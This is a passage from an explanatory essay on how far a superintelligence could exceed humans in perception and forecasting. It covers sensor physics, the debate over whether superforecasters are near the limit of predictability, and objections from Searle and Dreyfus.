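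Some human sensors are hard to improve. At the threshold of hearing, the eardrum moves less than the width of an atom. The rod cells used in night vision respond to single photons, the smallest possible amounts of light. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* reports that the eye can detect fewer than ten photons arriving within about 300 milliseconds.

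Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether a person can notice a single photon. Three young men sat in a light-proof chamber after more than half an hour in the dark. A crystal occasionally turned one photon into a pair. A camera detected one photon of the pair, which confirmed that the other had gone towards the subject's eye. In each trial, the subject heard two beeps and had to say which one had come with the photon.

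Out of 30,767 trials, 2,420 passed the check for a single photon. The subjects chose correctly in 51.6% of these, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.0545). When they felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time (*p* = 0.001). Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so even someone who noticed all of those signals and guessed the rest would score about 53%.

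The finding needs some caution because the three subjects' results were significant only when pooled. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* also cites another experiment with a single-photon source in which people detected hardly any single-photon responses. But rods respond to single photons whether or not a person can notice just one, so a better rod cell would gain little.

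A superintelligence could use instruments far more sensitive than the human eye. A fully open pupil is about 7 millimetres wide, so a telescope with a 10-metre mirror collects some two million times as much light. The telescope can also accumulate light for hours, while the eye does so for only a fraction of a second.

### Five ways to perceive more

The most obvious way to go beyond human senses is to measure wavelengths and quantities that people can't sense. Thermal cameras pick up body heat in the dark. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects gravitational waves by measuring changes of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's width in the length of a 4-kilometre tunnel. But people built these instruments and already use them, so a superintelligence would perceive more than an observatory's staff only if it read the instruments better or designed ones that the staff couldn't.

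Combining readings from many sensors in different places can reduce random error and locate the source of a signal. If *n* sensors measure the same thing and each makes an independent random error of typical size *σ*, their average has an error of about *σ*/√*n*. A hundred thermometers can therefore match one that is ten times as precise, though averaging does not remove an error they all share. Microphones with synchronized clocks can locate a gunshot from the differences in when they record it, because sound travels only about a third of a metre in a millisecond.

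A fibre-optic cable, possibly one that a telephone company laid years ago, can serve as thousands of vibration sensors at once. In a technique called distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end of the cable sends laser pulses down the glass, and tiny flaws scatter a little of the light back. The delay shows where the light scattered. A passing lorry or an earthquake stretches the glass slightly, which changes the light that returns from that spot. In a 50-kilometre cable, a pulse takes half a millisecond to go out and back, so the instrument can send 2,000 a second. With a measuring point every 10 metres, the cable acts as 5,000 sensors and produces 10 million readings a second. No team of people could watch that many readings, so software has to pick out the ones that matter.

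Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, a model released in July 2025, merges satellite photographs, radar, laser measurements of height and other records into 64 numbers a year for each 10-metre square of land. Google DeepMind reported that the model's average error rate on mapping tasks was 24% lower than that of the other models it tested. The improvement came from observations that people already had. But a yearly summary of 10-metre squares is far more useful for finding a new plantation than for finding a particular lorry.

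A machine can also get more information than a person can from the same signal. Suppose a patch of a video brightens and dims by 0.1 grey levels, while each pixel has random noise of 2 grey levels, so the flicker is not visible in any single pixel. Averaging 10,000 pixels cuts the noise to 0.02, which makes the flicker five times as large as the noise. A viewer cannot do this averaging by eye. A later section describes experiments on images and radio signals that have found other things people miss.

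Active probing means sending something out and measuring what comes back, as a bat does with sound and a doctor does by tapping a chest. Intelligence may help most with this kind of perception, because each probe can depend on the last result. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who halves the remaining possibilities with each question can pick out one item from about a million, while a player who asks about items one by one can check only 20. Probing also shows what causes what, because the observer decides when to act on the object. But probing from far away can take a lot of power. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, and seeing the same object from twice as far away takes 16 times the power. The object's owner may also detect the pulse.

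The last of the five ways needs no new signal from the outside world. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagines an AI with a sense for computer code. This sense would work like the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. It would detect small features and combine them into larger ones, without the AI having to reason about each line.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains that a sense for code would have to extract what stays the same across different programs, as human vision does across different lighting. A blue cup reflects different light at noon and under a yellow lamp, but people see it as blue both times. Similarly, the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, can be programmed in two common ways. One program calls itself to work out the two earlier numbers,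 and the other adds in a loop. A programmer has to work out that they give the same results, but an AI with a sense for code might just see it.

The LessWrong discussion *sensory modality for code* notes that a sense for perceiving code would discard most of its input, as vision does. This would sometimes hide important differences, such as how long programs take to run. To find the 50th Fibonacci number, the simplest recursive program makes about 40 billion calls, while a loop does about 50 additions, yet the sense might show the two as the same. It would also make errors, since no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same results. Still, human vision is useful despite its illusions, and people have nothing like it for code, account books or the genome. Sotala calls the idea speculative.

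### What physics allows

Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so a lens or mirror turns every point into a small blur. This is called diffraction. From a distance *R*, the smallest gap at which two points remain distinct is about

*s* = 1.22 × *λR*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength and *D* is the width of the lens or mirror, known as the aperture.

Suppose a superintelligence wants to see details of 1 centimetre on the ground from a satellite 500 kilometres up, using green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres. The aperture has to be

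*D* = 1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷ m) × (5 × 10⁵ m) / 0.01 m ≈ 30 m.

The Hubble telescope's 2.4-metre mirror would resolve details about 13 centimetres across from that height. The James Webb telescope's 6.5-metre mirror, which had to be folded to fit inside its rocket, would resolve about 5 centimetres. Radio waves 10 centimetres long pass through cloud, but using them would require an aperture about 6,000 kilometres wide, nearly the radius of the Earth.

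There are ways around the formula. Several small mirrors far apart can match the resolution of one huge mirror if the observer combines their light with errors much smaller than a wavelength. And an observer who knows that a blur comes from a single lamp can locate its centre much more precisely than the width of the blur. With 10,000 photons and a steady picture, the observer could use Hubble's 13-centimetre blur to locate the lamp to within a couple of millimetres. But this method depends on knowing what the object is, so it doesn't reveal the details of an unfamiliar one.

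The number of photons also limits how precisely a detector can measure light. Photons arrive at random, so if an average of *N* reach the detector, the count typically varies by √*N*, a relative error of 1/√*N*. Making a measurement ten times more precise takes a hundred times as much light.

On a sunny day, roughly 20 million visible photons a second would reach the 30-metre mirror from one square centimetre of ordinary ground. If the satellite pointed straight down, it would pass over each centimetre in about 1.4 microseconds and collect about 30 photons from each square centimetre. The error would be 18%, so pale grey would be hard to tell from slightly darker grey. If the satellite turned to follow the same spot for a millisecond, it would collect 20,000 photons and the error would fall below 1%. Under a full moon, the same patch would supply about 50 photons a second. These figures assume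 perfectly clear air and a detector that catches every photon, so a real satellite would do worse.

Better software can't make up for missing light. Let *X* be the scene, *Y* the recording, and *Z* whatever a computer produces from the recording alone. Information theory then guarantees that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Processing can bring out information or lose it, but can't add any. If a camera is so far from a number plate that an 8 and a B produce exactly the same pixels, then no program can tell them apart from those pixels.

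A program could still give the right answer if it knew from other sources that plates in that country always have a digit in that position. Software that sharpens blurred faces works in the same way, filling in what faces usually look like, and the result can be convincing and wrong. In the terms used here, such programs are predicting the missing details rather than perceiving them. A superintelligence might do this extremely well because it would know so much about the world, but it would do worst when the scene was unusual.

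### Building, placing and reaching the sensors

The easiest way to see details 1 centimetre across is to get closer. The required aperture shrinks in proportion to distance, so a drone 50 metres away needs a lens only 3 millimetres wide, about the size of a phone camera's. The remaining problem is getting a drone that close, with enough battery and a working radio link, without it being shot down.

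New kinds of instrument take longer to build. LIGO recorded its first gravitational wave in 2015, 25 years after its funders approved the project. Faster minds could have shortened the design work and perhaps found a cheaper detector, but someone would still have had to pour the concrete and pump the air out of kilometres of steel tube. To build such an instrument, an AI would need money and workers, or robots that could do the construction.

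A superintelligence might not have to build many sensors at first, because phones, cars, satellites and power meters already contain billions of them, and many of their readings go unexamined. With access to a large share of these readings, it could probably notice things that no existing institution does, because no institution has both the data and the capacity to compare it all. But the readings belong to thousands of companies and governments, some of which don't share them with each other, and many devices delete what they record within days. The sensors were also placed to suit their owners' purposes, so a camera over a car park can show who came to work but not what they said in a meeting.

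## The case that the best human forecasters are already near the limit

Some writers believe that even a mind that thinks faster and senses more than any person may do little better than trained people on most political and economic forecasting questions. On this view, trained people already extract nearly all the predictive value in the evidence, and most of their remaining error comes from the randomness of events. An AI with the same evidence would therefore make much the same errors.

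### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They compare AI with people who use AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools.

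Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about forecasting with chess, where machines far outplay people because the game rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They think few real-world tasks are like this. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the rest. In many other tasks, they argue, the events are partly random, so a large error is unavoidable, and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

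From this they make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction sets a high standard for AI because the human side includes elite teams with software, like the ones that won the IARPA tournament. An AI that beat a lone superforecaster would not refute it. The standard is also unclear, because a team whose tools included a strong language model could copy the model's forecasts and would hardly ever lose by much. The word "simple" presumably excludes such a model but allows something like a program that averages the team's answers.

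"Meaningfully" needs a number too, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for well-known human flaws such as poor calibration. The size of that allowance could decide the dispute. A forecaster who says 80% about events that happen 70% of the time worsens their Brier score by (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, as much as perfect reasoning gained over a coin flip in the earlier 60% example. If the allowance covers errors of that size, an AI could remove all of them, reach the limit of what anyone could predict, and still not count as meaningfully better.

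Narayanan and Kapoor infer the limit from the apparent randomness of politics, and they don't measure how close people are to it. They describe their essay as the statement of a worldview. The essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they write that they don't know what comes after it.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. The group, which expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, gives three arguments.

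How good the best human forecaster is depends on the size of the population. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people would lose to the best in a city of a million, who would lose to the best in the world. A population larger than today's would presumably produce someone better still.

The history of forecasting gives a second reason to doubt that the best human forecasters are near the limit. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. In 2010 they would have pointed to individual superforecasters, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters working without software. Each guess would have been too low, and the AI Futures Project suspects that the latest one is too.

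The third is the familiar point that natural selection did not shape brains for forecasting. Our ancestors did not leave more descendants by assigning accurate probabilities to future events.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require the brain to be optimal, however. An ordinary brain can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it could likewise reach the limit of election forecasting if the only available evidence were a few polls and the state of the economy, and everything else were luck.

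The historical argument is better because it concerns forecasting itself. But a long run of broken records doesn't show how far away the limit is, since the size of the improvements matters more than their number. The men's 100 metres world record was broken repeatedly between 1968 and 2009, yet it fell only from 9.95 seconds to 9.58, a total of less than 4%.

Superforecasters were much more accurate than the other volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. According to Sotala, their Brier score at the end of the first year was about 0.125 on the modern scale, against 0.185 for the others. Sotala also repeats a claim that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. That claim deserves some caution, because it comes from an unnamed project participant who spoke to a newspaper columnist, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed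 nor denied it. If it is true, professionals with better evidence than the superforecasters were far from the limit of forecasting accuracy. Neither comparison shows how close the superforecasters were to that limit.

The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It calls forecasting a well-chosen example and says the room for improvement "may not be very much".

### Do the returns to intelligence run out?

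In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala summarises an older version of the argument, which the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made in 2016 about intelligence in general. Lawrence argued that extra intelligence helps very little past some point, because the number of ways events could unfold grows exponentially the further ahead one looks, and errors in the forecaster's model accumulate with each step.

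Suppose a crisis can develop in ten different ways each month, and a forecaster examines every possible sequence of events. A forecaster who can examine a million sequences can look six months ahead. One with a thousand times as much computing power can examine a billion and look nine months ahead. Looking twelve months ahead would require another thousandfold increase in computing power.

This argument supports the existence of a limit but doesn't show where it is. Lawrence himself tended to agree with Bostrom that it was far above human ability.

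The technology writer Kevin Kelly suspects that the limit of intelligence is close to the human level. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he points out that no physical quantity known to science is infinite, and he concludes that intelligence is probably finite too. He then asks what evidence there is that people are not already at or just below the maximum. The question is fair, but a lack of evidence for a much higher limit would not show that people are near it. Speed is also finite, and the AI Futures Project observes that the fastest human sprint, about 25 miles an hour, would be a poor estimate of the speed of light.

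Kelly argues in the same essay that intelligence has many dimensions, and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing. If he is right, we have to ask whether people are at the maximum for each ability separately, because asking about intelligence as a whole makes little sense. Kelly accepts that machines already exceed people in some abilities, such as arithmetic and memory.

He also argues against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thought holds back progress. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is close to Benthall's point that a predictor cannot get more data by rewriting itself, and it applies to politics as well. Whether one country will invade another next month may depend on a decision that five people have already made in private. Outsiders can estimate the chance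 that they have made it, but however well they reason, they cannot know without direct evidence, such as a recording of the discussion.

Sotala answers Lawrence by pointing to superforecasters. Their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than the other volunteers' forecasts of events 100 days away. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors, since some of them spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions. They predicted about three times as far ahead without anything like the thousandfold increase in effort from the example above. This is possible because most sequences of events lead to one of a few outcomes, so a good forecaster can look for the few facts that decide between those outcomes instead of working through every sequence.

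People's mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, according to research Sotala cites. When superforecasters discussed whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014, one of them weighed the country's large reserves against its need for money at home and concluded that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". Saudi Arabia did not support the cuts. Sotala thinks a machine with more working memory could turn such considerations into an explicit model with thousands of variables, pursue many lines of research at once and correct the model after each result.

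Finer probability estimates do seem to improve forecasts. Superforecasters distinguished between chances of 3% and 4%, and their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 5%. But Sotala calls the size of a machine's likely advantage "unclear". He also notes that human accuracy on geopolitical questions falls towards chance for events three to five years away. The available evidence might be too weak for any forecaster to do better at that range, or the limit might apply only to humans.

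### Reeves's exception for forecasting

Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist who once studied prediction markets at Yahoo, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting, though he sides with their opponents on almost everything else. He set out his view in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who expects AI to far exceed the best human forecasters.

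Reeves thinks that AI will eventually be wildly superhuman at most things, "just not forecasting in particular", though he allows that it may become slightly superhuman at that too. He thinks most events that people want to predict are about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. For example, a match between two top teams is close to a coin flip. Knowing which team has home advantage helps a little, and reading the star players' social media helps a tiny bit more, but no further information would improve the forecast.

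Reeves therefore rejects forecasting as a test of whether AI will turn out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception and forecasting as typical, while Reeves thinks the opposite. He compares their prediction to saying that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. That would be true, but it wouldn't be a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence.

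Reeves writes that "not even a superintelligence" could do much better than a simple rule at picking the winner of a match. He takes this back in a footnote, saying that all bets may be off for an actual superintelligence and that he is talking about the next couple of years. So his forecast is about systems that fall short of superintelligence. His reason, however, would apply to any predictor. If a match is close to a coin flip given everything anyone can observe beforehand, a superintelligence with the same observations could not do much better than chance either. The footnote makes sense only if Reeves suspects that a superintelligence would find something that all present methods miss.

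### What the 2010 study measured

Reeves's view comes largely from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010), a study he carried out with three colleagues at Yahoo. They examined how much more accurate prediction markets are than cheaper methods, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of about 100 films. They would have preferred political questions, but sport and films supply far more events, and the betting markets are large. Gamblers in Nevada alone bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

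For football they compared six methods. Two were betting markets. Two were polls, one of which paid 100 people online three cents a prediction whether they were right or wrong, while the other averaged the entries to a contest with cash prizes. The last two were formulas. The baseline formula gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. The win-loss formula also used the teams' recent records:

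chance of a home win = 0.58 + (*H* − *V*)/2,

where *H* is the share of its last 16 games that the home team won and *V* is the same share for the visitors. A home team with 12 wins has a share of 0.75, and visitors with 4 wins have 0.25, so the formula gives the home team 0.58 + 0.25 = 83%. It ignores injuries, the weather and the identity of every player.

The study reports root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For probabilities, squaring this error gives the Brier score. Goel and colleagues also converted each method's forecasts into predictions of the final points difference.

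| Method | Error in probability | Brier score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting markets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 13.3 |
| Contest entries, averaged | 0.47 | 0.22 | 13.4 |
| Win-loss formula | 0.47 | 0.22 | 13.7 |
| Baseline formula | 0.49 | 0.24 | 14.5 |

The betting markets' error in points was only 3% smaller than a one-line formula's and 1% smaller than the contest entries'. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, about 0.04 worse than the markets' score.

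Two forecasters can have similar scores because both are near the limit or because both miss the same things. For football, the first explanation looks more likely, because anyone who found what the market was missing could have made a lot of money betting on it. Goel and colleagues tried to improve on the market's predictions by adding information about which teams were playing, and the error did not fall. But gamblers could bet only on what they knew, and a machine that noticed a hidden injury from the way a quarterback walked might still beat them.

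Markets sometimes have a larger lead. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010), in *Corporate prediction markets*, studied markets in which employees of Google, Ford and a third company bet on questions about their own firms. The markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower than that of the firms' experts, which is a cut of up to about 13% in root mean squared error, four times the gain in football. Because this comparison is with experts instead of a formula, the gap may reflect poor forecasts by the experts as much as good ones by the markets.

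### Alexander's reply

Alexander, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, answered Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

He first objects that the 3% is hard to interpret. The win-loss formula reduced the baseline's error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) The market's extra knowledge therefore reduced the error half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The formula's squared error was about 11% lower than the baseline's, and the market's was about 16% lower. By these measures, the market's lead looks substantial.

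Alexander makes a similar point about films, where he gives the markets' advantage over a simple model as 6%. The model used the number of screens showing the film and the volume of Google searches for it, so it could already tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film. The study also measured errors on a logarithmic scale, and Alexander thinks that 6% on such a scale "is already starting to sound pretty good". But if the model's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of two, a 6% cut in the logarithmic error would only bring that down to a factor of about 1.9.

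His main argument is that people design sport to be unpredictable. Nobody would watch a contest in which the tallest team always won. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal, then put the same number of players on a symmetrical field under the same rules. Governments and economies have no such rules to keep the odds of each outcome close to 50%.

Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection. They repeated the football analysis using only games between a winning team and a losing one, about 37% of all games. The markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the win-loss formula's was 13.5, so the gap stayed small even when the teams were unequal. In baseball, which has no strict salary cap, the market and the formula were practically indistinguishable. Alexander also asked an AI coding tool to repeat the study with recent bets from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi.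 The tool reported almost the same results as the 2010 study, though he says he couldn't follow its reasoning and won't vouch for it.

He is unconvinced by the lopsided games because of figures from Metaculus, a website where people forecast mostly geopolitical questions. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant answer of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the betting markets in the football study beat it by 0.04. If the football result applied directly to world events, the professionals would already have removed three times as much uncertainty as existed.

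That is a good reason not to apply the football figure to politics, but a weaker reason to think the professionals can still improve. Alexander himself explains that geopolitics includes very easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. If the evidence supports 99% for half of a set of questions and 60% for the other half, the best possible forecaster expects a score of about 0.01 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, or 0.125 overall. That beats a constant forecast of 50% by 0.125, almost exactly the professionals' lead, even though no one could do better on these questions. To find out how much skill can improve scores, one would have to compare the professionals with a simple rule that already gets the easy questions right, as the football study did.

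Alexander adds that some long-range questions may involve very little luck. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 depends on how the technology develops and on whether cheap machine labour would replace human work or make it more valuable. He suggests that a genius who understood both subjects could know almost everything relevant to the answer. This seems optimistic, since laws, wars and elections over a quarter of a century would also affect the outcome. But he is probably right that the share of luck varies widely between questions, which a single figure for all forecasting obscures.

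### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander then tries to estimate the limit. He uses a scale based on Metaculus results, on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect score is 100. Answering 50% to everything scores −20. Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

He offers three analogies for how far the best possible AI might exceed the best people. One is based on the football and film study and gives a limit of 56 if the AI's lead over people equals the markets' lead over simple models. Another is based on recent human progress and gives a limit of 65 if the AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals.

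Alexander's last analogy is chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put people ahead again. The handicap needed has since grown to about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. Three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He equates that gap with the one between Samotsvety and the professionals, and gets a limit of about 85.

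To make the scores easier to understand, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and works out the average probability the best possible AI would give that event.

| Analogy | Limit on the scale | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Computers against people at chess | 85 | 62% |

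These small average gains can reflect larger differences on individual questions. Suppose that on questions where the market's forecast is 50%, a well-calibrated AI gives half of the events a 64% chance and the other half 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Even the lowest of Alexander's estimates is therefore consistent with an AI whose forecasts typically differ from the market's by 14 percentage points, in the right direction more often than not. The highest is consistent with differences of about 25 points.

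By the same calculation, a well-calibrated forecaster facing markets at 50% would improve on the market's Brier score by half the distance between the average in the table and 50%, which gives gains of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. An AI with the largest gain would beat the market by about as much as superforecasters beat the other volunteers in the Good Judgment Project's first year, although the questions were different.

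Alexander acknowledges that his scores are rough, calling some of them "napkin-math" and saying that he relied increasingly on AI to produce them. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal gains in accuracy. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own record, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the team's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 to 5, and the limit implied by the second analogy falls from 65 to 45. The limit implied by the chess analogy, which multiplies the same gap by three, falls from 85 to around 50 or 55.

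A deeper problem with the chess analogy is that chess has no luck or hidden information, so only calculation separates a grandmaster from perfect play. A forecaster also lacks facts that nobody has observed. Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument is that forecasting differs from chess in this respect, so an estimate based on treating the two alike is not evidence against it. Alexander answers a different objection from some of his early readers, that a machine can practise chess, but not geopolitics, against itself. He says this affects how hard it is to build a great forecaster, and that the analogy concerns how far top humans are from perfect play.

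The football analogy is the most cautious of the three, but like the other two it assumes part of the answer. It supposes that AI will produce a gain as large as the one markets produced. The gain would be zero if the markets had already reached the limit, and it could be larger if AI is a much bigger improvement than markets were. Alexander acknowledges this and allows that the true number could be "totally different".

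None of the analogies separates better reasoning from better evidence. An AI that read every local newspaper in every language would have public evidence that no human team has time to read. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be wrong about such an AI even if it is right about one that reads only what the human team reads.

Metaculus scores also cover only the questions that somebody has thought to ask. Alexander expects a much better forecaster to notice dangers that nobody has written a question about, perhaps including a new pandemic before 2020, and to make better decisions about how to respond. A forecasting contest wouldn't measure either ability, because the organisers choose the questions in advance.

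## Objections from the philosophy of mind

So far, a good prediction has meant an accurate probability, and perception has meant getting usable information. Some philosophers think these definitions leave out the mind. They say a machine doesn't believe its forecasts or see what its cameras record, so it can't be better than people at knowing or seeing. Others argue that a machine without a human body or mind will never match people's results either.

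### Performance, understanding and experience

Performance is how accurate a system's forecasts are and how well its actions succeed. Understanding is grasping what the forecasts are about. Experience is what it feels like to be the system, if it feels like anything. A barometer connected to a bell can warn of storms without understanding the weather, and a newborn baby presumably experiences thunder without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that machines, too, might have understanding without experience, or experience without understanding. A program might understand language without being conscious, while a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

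In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion will probably produce superintelligence, which he defines as an intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument does not require machines to be conscious, and he points out that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds. He discusses consciousness mainly in connection with uploading, or copying a person's brain into a computer, because anyone considering it would want to know whether the copy would feel anything.

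The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers, whose reply (2012) repeats that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless "defeating conditions" hold, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. In one response, the computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned whether machines could keep improving, drawing partly on the theory of computation. Muehlhauser (2012) answered that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the same part of the argument, doubting that growth in intelligence would keep accelerating. McDermott and Thorstad both argue about performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates speed from intelligence and also considers a different subject, namely what people inside and outside such an explosion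 would experience.

One way to sort the objections is to ask whether a machine's Brier score would be any worse if the objection were correct.

### Searle's room and the observer's eye

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He wrote that superintelligent computers would have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". His reasons come from the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980.

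Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He doesn't know that they are questions, but he follows the book and passes back symbols that are good answers. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. Searle understands none of it, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. He concludes that no computer can understand a language just by running a program.

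The most common reply is that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Others think the running program might create a separate mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher David Cole's suggestion of asking the room in Chinese what it had for breakfast. The answer would not be about Searle's breakfast, so if anyone understands the question, it is someone other than Searle.

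This dispute makes no difference to forecasting. Suppose the questions ask for the chance of rain tomorrow and following the book produces excellent forecasts. Searle wouldn't know that he was forecasting anything. The room's Brier score would be the same whether he, the system or nobody understood the questions, because the score depends only on the stated probabilities and whether it rains.

Searle has another argument, which seems to undermine the score itself. He says that a person adding 2 and 2 really computes, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. As the philosopher John Preston explains in his critique of this argument, Searle holds that "syntax" doesn't name a physical property of the machine. For example, engineers usually treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If they swapped the labels, a circuit that computes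 "and" would compute "or", even though nothing inside it had changed. Searle therefore calls a computer's calculations "observer relative", and in his letter to The New York Review of Books he says the same of the information in books and temperature gauges.

But once people have chosen the Celsius scale, a gauge that reads 5 degrees too high is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Similarly, people decide that certain marks on a screen mean "70% chance of rain", but how good the forecast was depends on the weather. Searle's own philosophy allows for this. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes his 1995 book, in which he says that money exists only because people believe in it, but that many facts about it are still objective. The accuracy of a machine's forecasts could be a fact of this kind.

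Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, made a related point in the same exchange of letters. He argued that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal eating it, but isn't a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Floridi agrees with Searle that digital systems can't think, but says that ordinary devices outperform people at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

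Searle accepts that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and asks who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. But he says malice can't be real without consciousness. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, answers by putting a "z", for "zombie", in front of each mental term. A chess program that adjusts itself by playing fast games may start to value positions with both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. Searle can insist that this is only a z-desire, but the program still moves its rooks there. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) also points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is explicitly noncommittal about consciousness.

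Searle also compares a computer model of a brain with a computer model of a heart, which can't pump blood. An artificial heart has to do what a real heart does. In The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ned O'Gorman replies that even an artificial heart copies the original only in part, since it may not skip a beat in a moment of terror. It counts as a heart because it pumps. Likewise, a computer that copies only a forecaster's ability to give accurate probabilities would do the forecaster's job, because its simulated forecasts would be actual forecasts.

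### Dreyfus and the sense of what matters

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, did expect the lack of a human mind to affect AI's performance. His work was also easier to test than most philosophy. Brey (2001) credits him with using phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, to reach specific conclusions about AI.

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that such predictions would fail, and *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that he was eventually proved right. He was right about the 1967 date, but his report of 1965, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, went much further. It divided intelligent activity into four kinds and accepted that digital computers could manage two of them, rote association and simple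 formal problems. The other two kinds included chess, translation and recognizing varied or distorted patterns. Dreyfus wrote that significant progress on these would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the brain.

That prediction failed. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that human masters play quite differently, but computers can beat them anyway. Digital computers also translate between languages and recognise faces and handwriting, using neural networks. One could call these networks Dreyfus's different sort of computer because they are loosely modelled on the brain, but they are programs that run on digital chips.

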